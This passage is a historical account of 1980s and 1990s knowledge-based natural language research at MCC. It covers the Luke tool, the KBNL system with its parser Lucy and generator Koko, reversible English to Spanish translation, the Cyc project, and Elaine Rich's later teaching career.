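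The main benefit was a command called Search For, which used Lucy to find entries in the knowledge base from English descriptions. When a developer typed "the current user", Lucy translated the phrase into a query for a human who had an account on a processor and was logged in on it, and Luke returned the matching entry. Without this command, developers had to look through diagrams of the classes, which was difficult in a large knowledge base. Each search also tested the mappings, since a bad mapping would produce a bad result. Developers could also submit whole sentences to see what the finished application would receive from its users. Kevin Knight, who continued to work on Luke in later years, designed some of the tools for finding errors in the mappings.

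The dictionary also helped catch a common mistake in team projects, in which someone creates a class that already exists under another name. When a developer linked a noun to a new class, Luke reported how many mappings the noun already had and where they led. A developer who entered "dog" for a new class would see that the word already mapped to *canine*.

These benefits are plausible, but Wroblewski and Rich did not compare teams with and without Luke or count how often its suggested mappings were right. Neither of the two 1988 papers reports measurements of accuracy or time saved.

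### Luke and TEAM

According to Wroblewski and Rich, TEAM and similar tools, such as TELI and to a lesser degree IRACQ, were meant to move between existing applications, usually databases, that the interface builders could not change. A database often lacks an explicit system of concepts, so these tools focused on building one to link English words to the database's contents. Wroblewski and Rich rejected this approach because they thought it could produce only interfaces that translate each sentence into a single command. They wanted English to be part of the application's design from the start.

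However, Luke offered much less to anyone with a finished product. A company could in principle attach an interface like TEAM to a database it had used for years, but to get the full benefit of Luke it had to begin the interface while it was still designing the knowledge base. This was a narrower kind of portability than the group had originally intended, and it mattered to MCC's shareholders, some of whom presumably hoped to add English to software they already sold.

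## KBNL, Cyc and Rich's return to Texas, 1988 to 2016

After the 1988 papers, Rich's group added a program that generated English and combined it with Lucy and Luke in a larger system, KBNL (knowledge-based natural language). Rich and three co-authors described KBNL in *Knowledge and Natural Language Processing* (Barnett, Knight and colleagues, 1990), published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in August 1990. The article appeared directly after one about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project at MCC to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

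### The parts of KBNL

Lucy understood English, the new program Koko generated it, and Luke helped people enter the words both programs needed. The abstract of *Knowledge and natural language processing* lists two novel features of KBNL: it cleanly separated knowledge of language from knowledge of the world, and it used its existing knowledge to help acquire new words.

*Strategies in NLP knowledge engineering*, a European survey of the field by Bech, Moens and Navarretta (1993), uses turtles to explain the separation. The class of turtles and the word "turtle" had independent entries in different parts of the knowledge base. KBNL's developers believed that this made the system linguistically more robust and better at solving problems. The separation also makes it easier to add a second language, since the Spanish word for a turtle can be added without a new entry for the animal.

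The group was developing three applications. Show let people explore and query Cyc, Scan retrieved texts, and a prototype translated between English and Spanish.

### Rules that ran in both directions

In 1988, Wittenburg and Barnett doubted that a program could use Lucy's grammar to generate English. In KBNL, Lucy and Koko shared a grammar, a dictionary, and rules for expressions whose meanings are not in any dictionary. Barnett and Mani described these rules in *Using Bidirectional Semantic Rules for Generation* in June 1990.

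Some of these rules covered noun compounds. Lucy's builders had earlier stored the difference between olive oil and baby oil with the individual concepts. Barnett and Mani wanted a program to handle "safflower oil" as soon as it had acquired "safflower" as the name of a plant, without a second dictionary meaning for the word. They therefore wrote general rules that Lucy ran forwards to understand an expression and Koko ran backwards to produce one.

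One rule allowed an artist's name to stand for the artist's works. To interpret "Joyce", Lucy started with James Joyce, looked up what he had created, and found that they were books. It could then take "Joyce" to mean a book by Joyce. Koko applied the rule in reverse, starting with a description of a book whose creator was James Joyce and ending with the name alone. Reversing the rule was easy because Cyc automatically kept the inverse of every relation. If a book had Joyce as its creator, Cyc could also look up what Joyce had created.

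Koko could also apply several rules in turn. For example, it produced "Lisp machine repair" from a description of repairing a computer that ran the programming language Lisp.

The rules determined which expressions Koko could generate, but didn't choose among them. By default it chose words from the dictionary first, then compounds, then names used for something else. Since ordinary words can nearly always express the meaning, Koko would never have called a book "Joyce" unless another component limited the length. A three-word limit would rule out "a book by Joyce" but allow "Joyce". Barnett and Mani acknowledged that people also use names this way to sound informal or familiar, and that it can confuse a listener. Somebody who has just heard about "an Orvis fishing rod" will probably understand "an Orvis", but might not have understood it without the earlier mention.

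### Two Spanish words for fish

The translator used Lucy and Koko together. *Reversible Machine Translation* (Barnett, Mani and colleagues, 1991), which Rich co-wrote, describes how Koko turned Lucy's final translation of a sentence into a sentence in the other language. Many other translation programs used transfer rules, which convert the structures of one language into those of another. Such programs need separate rules for every pair of languages, or ten pairs for five languages, whereas KBNL needed one description of each language.

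Translation was hard when one language required information that the other left out. Spanish uses "pez" for a fish in its natural state and "pescado" for one caught for food. A transfer program can choose "pescado" in "John ate fish for dinner" by checking the verb. But Barnett, Mani and colleagues (1991) point out in *Capturing Language-Specific Semantic Distinctions in Interlingua-Based MT* that most such programs could not distinguish "There were five fish in the lake" from "There were five fish in the casserole", which have the same grammar.

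For the casserole sentence, KBNL's procedure for choosing words works like this:

1. Lucy produces assertions that there are some fish, that there are five of them, and that they were in a casserole. It marks the past tense as forced, because English grammar requires a speaker to choose a tense.
2. Koko looks up the concept of a fish and finds "pez". The Spanish dictionary lists this as the default word and "pescado" as the special word for caught fish.
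3. Koko checks whether English has its own special word for caught fish. If it had one, the writer would have chosen not to use it, and Koko could ignore "pescado". English has none.
4. Koko queries the knowledge base, within a fixed limit of effort, to find out whether the context implies that somebody caught the fish. If it does, Koko uses "pescado". Otherwise, as with the fish in the lake, it uses "pez".

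In the other direction, Koko has to discard information. English has no word for "pescado", so Koko moves up to the more general concept and finds "fish". It normally leaves out the fact that the fish was caught, which Spanish vocabulary forced the writer to include, and so avoids the unnatural "I ate a caught fish". It keeps such a fact only if the reader needs it and could not infer it. If a Japanese recipe calls for "gohan", cooked rice, the English version has to include "cooked", because recipes often call for raw rice too.

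The fourth step works only if the knowledge base can supply the answer. For the casserole, it would have to contain or infer that the dish holds cooked food and that people catch fish before they cook them. Barnett and colleagues considered this dependence an advantage, because translations would improve as the knowledge base did. They reported no test of how often the translator was right. Koko also handled only the wording of a message, not the choice of what to say. An English speaker may say "I have a headache" where a Japanese speaker says, literally, "my head hurts", and the group had only proposals for translating between such different descriptions.

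The translator largely resolved the 1988 doubts about reusing Lucy's grammar, since the group now had a prototype that used one description of each language for both understanding and generation. It is uncertain how much English and Spanish these descriptions covered, because neither the paper on semantic rules nor *Reversible Machine Translation* gives figures.

The group had also moved away from a strictly fixed order of stages. Lucy and Koko now used a blackboard, the kind of shared store that Passonneau and colleagues recommended in the same year as the KBNL article. Too many readings remained a problem, because each rule like the one for artists' names added more. According to Bech and colleagues, Lucy limited the number of readings by assigning a level of effort to each rule.

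### Cyc's hand-written common sense

A program that has to reason about anything a text mentions, from casseroles to lakes, needs an enormous knowledge base, and MCC had been building one since 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) identified two limits on large software: it failed on problems its builders had not foreseen, and it took too much labour to build. *Common Sense Reasoning* illustrates the first limit with a program that has many rules about skin diseases but lacks general facts, such as that inanimate objects do not get diseases. Its rules are useless on any other subject.

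Lenat's team began with a one-volume encyclopedia and divided its articles into 400 types. According to Bech and colleagues, the staff encoded one or two articles of each type in full, writing down the facts an article stated and then the facts its writer had assumed readers already knew. They attached each fact to the most general class for which it was true, so that subclasses would inherit it. Two to four dozen people would then enter the remaining 99 percent by copying and changing similar entries. To test Cyc's knowledge of a topic, the team encoded stories about it and checked whether Cyc could answer questions about them.

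The unstated facts were the main point of the exercise. *Natural Language Processing* (2012) gives the example that you should carry a container open on one side with the open end up. Bech and colleagues objected that the procedure had no criterion for stopping. Each assumed fact rests on further assumptions, so the staff could repeat the same steps thousands of times.

The team also had to develop a language, CycL, for the facts. It grew out of frames, which are records that list an object's properties, such as a book's author and subject. Frames suit simple facts but are awkward for statements with "or", "not" or "every". Predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic, handles these well, but general reasoning in it can be slow. By 1990 Cyc therefore had two levels. At the epistemological level, people and other programs expressed facts in predicate calculus. At the heuristic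 level, Cyc used special representations and procedures that made inference fast. A tool called TELL-ASK converted between the two.

*Cyc*, the project's article in the August 1990 issue, set a target of about 100 million axioms. People would enter the first part by hand, and in the later phases Cyc would acquire most of its knowledge by reading. But a program needs a knowledge base in order to read, as Lucy did to interpret ambiguous words and pronouns. Language researchers therefore wanted something like Cyc, which itself needed a working language program to reach its planned size. Lenat chose to postpone the reading until people had entered enough knowledge to support it.

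### How KBNL used Cyc

The language group's 1987 and 1988 papers do not mention Cyc, although both projects were at MCC. The projects were linked by June 1990, when Barnett and Mani reported that KBNL translated English into assertions in the Cyc knowledge base's interface language. Their rule for artists' names relied on Cyc's inverse relations, but they noted that builders could define the inverses themselves if a knowledge base lacked them.

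KBNL had a generic interface that let it work with any knowledge base that covered the subject, not only Cyc. The 1991 translator still depended on general knowledge, but instead of Cyc it used a frame-based system that came out of a doctoral thesis at the University of Texas.

In return, Show and the Cyc editor built with the Human Interface Tool Suite gave Cyc's staff some help in working with the knowledge base. Lenat's plan eventually required help with reading texts to fill Cyc, but none of the three applications that Bech and colleagues list used KBNL for this.

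In January 1995 a new company, Cycorp, took over the development of Cyc. Its language software probably does not descend directly from KBNL, though some of its designers may have known the earlier work. Both had a dictionary, a parser and a semantic interpreter, but so did many other systems, so the resemblance is weak evidence of descent. The designers of a later Cyc interpreter, which matched sentences against templates with constraints on meaning, named two other inspirations: Charles Fillmore's FrameNet (a 1990s project on the situations that words evoke) and work at Carnegie Mellon on translating by example.

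### What became of the reading plan

Cyc never reached the stage where reading text replaced entering knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995) described tools that kept dozens of people focused while they entered knowledge. An English interface later let people contribute without writing CycL, and *Natural Language Processing* predicted that millions might do so, but specialists still did most of the work. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), an account sympathetic to Cyc, reports that logicians and programmers spent four decades and 2,000 person-years building the knowledge base.

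The staff found ways to save labour. They loaded the biological classification of living things into Cyc and added a single rule that two groups share no members unless one is part of the other. This saved them from stating separately that no dog is a cat, no cat is a beetle, and so on. Other tools prompted them to generalise a fact before entering it and warned them when it seemed to contradict an existing one, much as Luke had warned developers about words that already had a meaning.

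*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) reports that Cyc contained about 1.5 million general concepts and 25 million rules and assertions. This is a quarter of the 1990 target, if the two figures count the same kind of thing. Language remained a weak point. Stanford researchers who wanted to use an early research release of Cyc could not get its language components to work and planned to use their own parser. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still has a chapter on language understanding titled "The Next Frontier".

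Meanwhile, other researchers had found a way to get knowledge from text without first building a program that understood it. As large collections of electronic text became available, programs could learn from them which words occur together and which translations are likely. The change was gradual, and *Domain-Specific Knowledge Acquisition for Conceptual Sentence Analysis*, a thesis written as these collections were spreading, still counts hand-built systems among the best at reading and summarising real texts, though each was limited to its own subject.

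Kevin Knight, who had worked on Luke and KBNL, followed the same course. He published *Learning Word Meanings by Instruction* in 1996, then became a leading researcher in statistical machine translation, in which a program learns from texts that people have already translated. Such a program can learn the difference between "pez" and "pescado" from examples, without anyone entering facts about fish.

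By 2021 the leading methods for common-sense reasoning itself relied largely on statistical language models. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) lists tasks that Cyc's builders originally wanted it to support and that have since advanced greatly, including information retrieval, translation, and language and speech understanding. KBNL's applications fall within that list. For translation and question answering, at least, the need that brought KBNL and Cyc together has largely disappeared. The paper still argues for a new knowledge resource, on the grounds that the knowledge in language models is mostly implicit and that practical applications suffer from the lack of a large common-sense knowledge base.

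### Rich after MCC

Rich and Knight published the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence elected Rich a fellow that year. A third edition of the book, with revisions by S. B. Nair, followed in 2009.

Rich left MCC in 1993 and returned to the University of Texas in 1998. According to InformIT she returned as a senior lecturer, but according to another account she was an adjunct associate professor until she became a senior lecturer in 2000. She taught artificial intelligence, natural language processing and automata theory, the study of abstract machines and what they can compute. During two years as the department's associate chair for academic affairs, she also oversaw a major redesign of the undergraduate curriculum and the start of an honours programme and a computing summer camp for high school girls.

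Her next textbook, *Automata, Computability and Complexity*, came out in 2007. On her home page, Rich explains that courses usually taught this theory separately from the hardware and software it had influenced. The book keeps the standard order of topics, from simple machines to the limits of practical computation, but links them throughout to applications, including natural language processing, which uses the material on grammars and parsing.

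In a statement published by the University of Texas System, Rich described teaching professional ethics and two theory courses to computer science students who were mainly interested in programming. She also taught a first-year seminar on attempts to build artificial people. Her last big project was FREGE, an online textbook of logic and discrete mathematics with more than 500 problems and exercises and 69 videos. She and her colleagues tried it in a computer science course in 2014, then used it in a course on the foundations of logical thought in the autumns of 2015 and 2016. Rich retired in December 2016.
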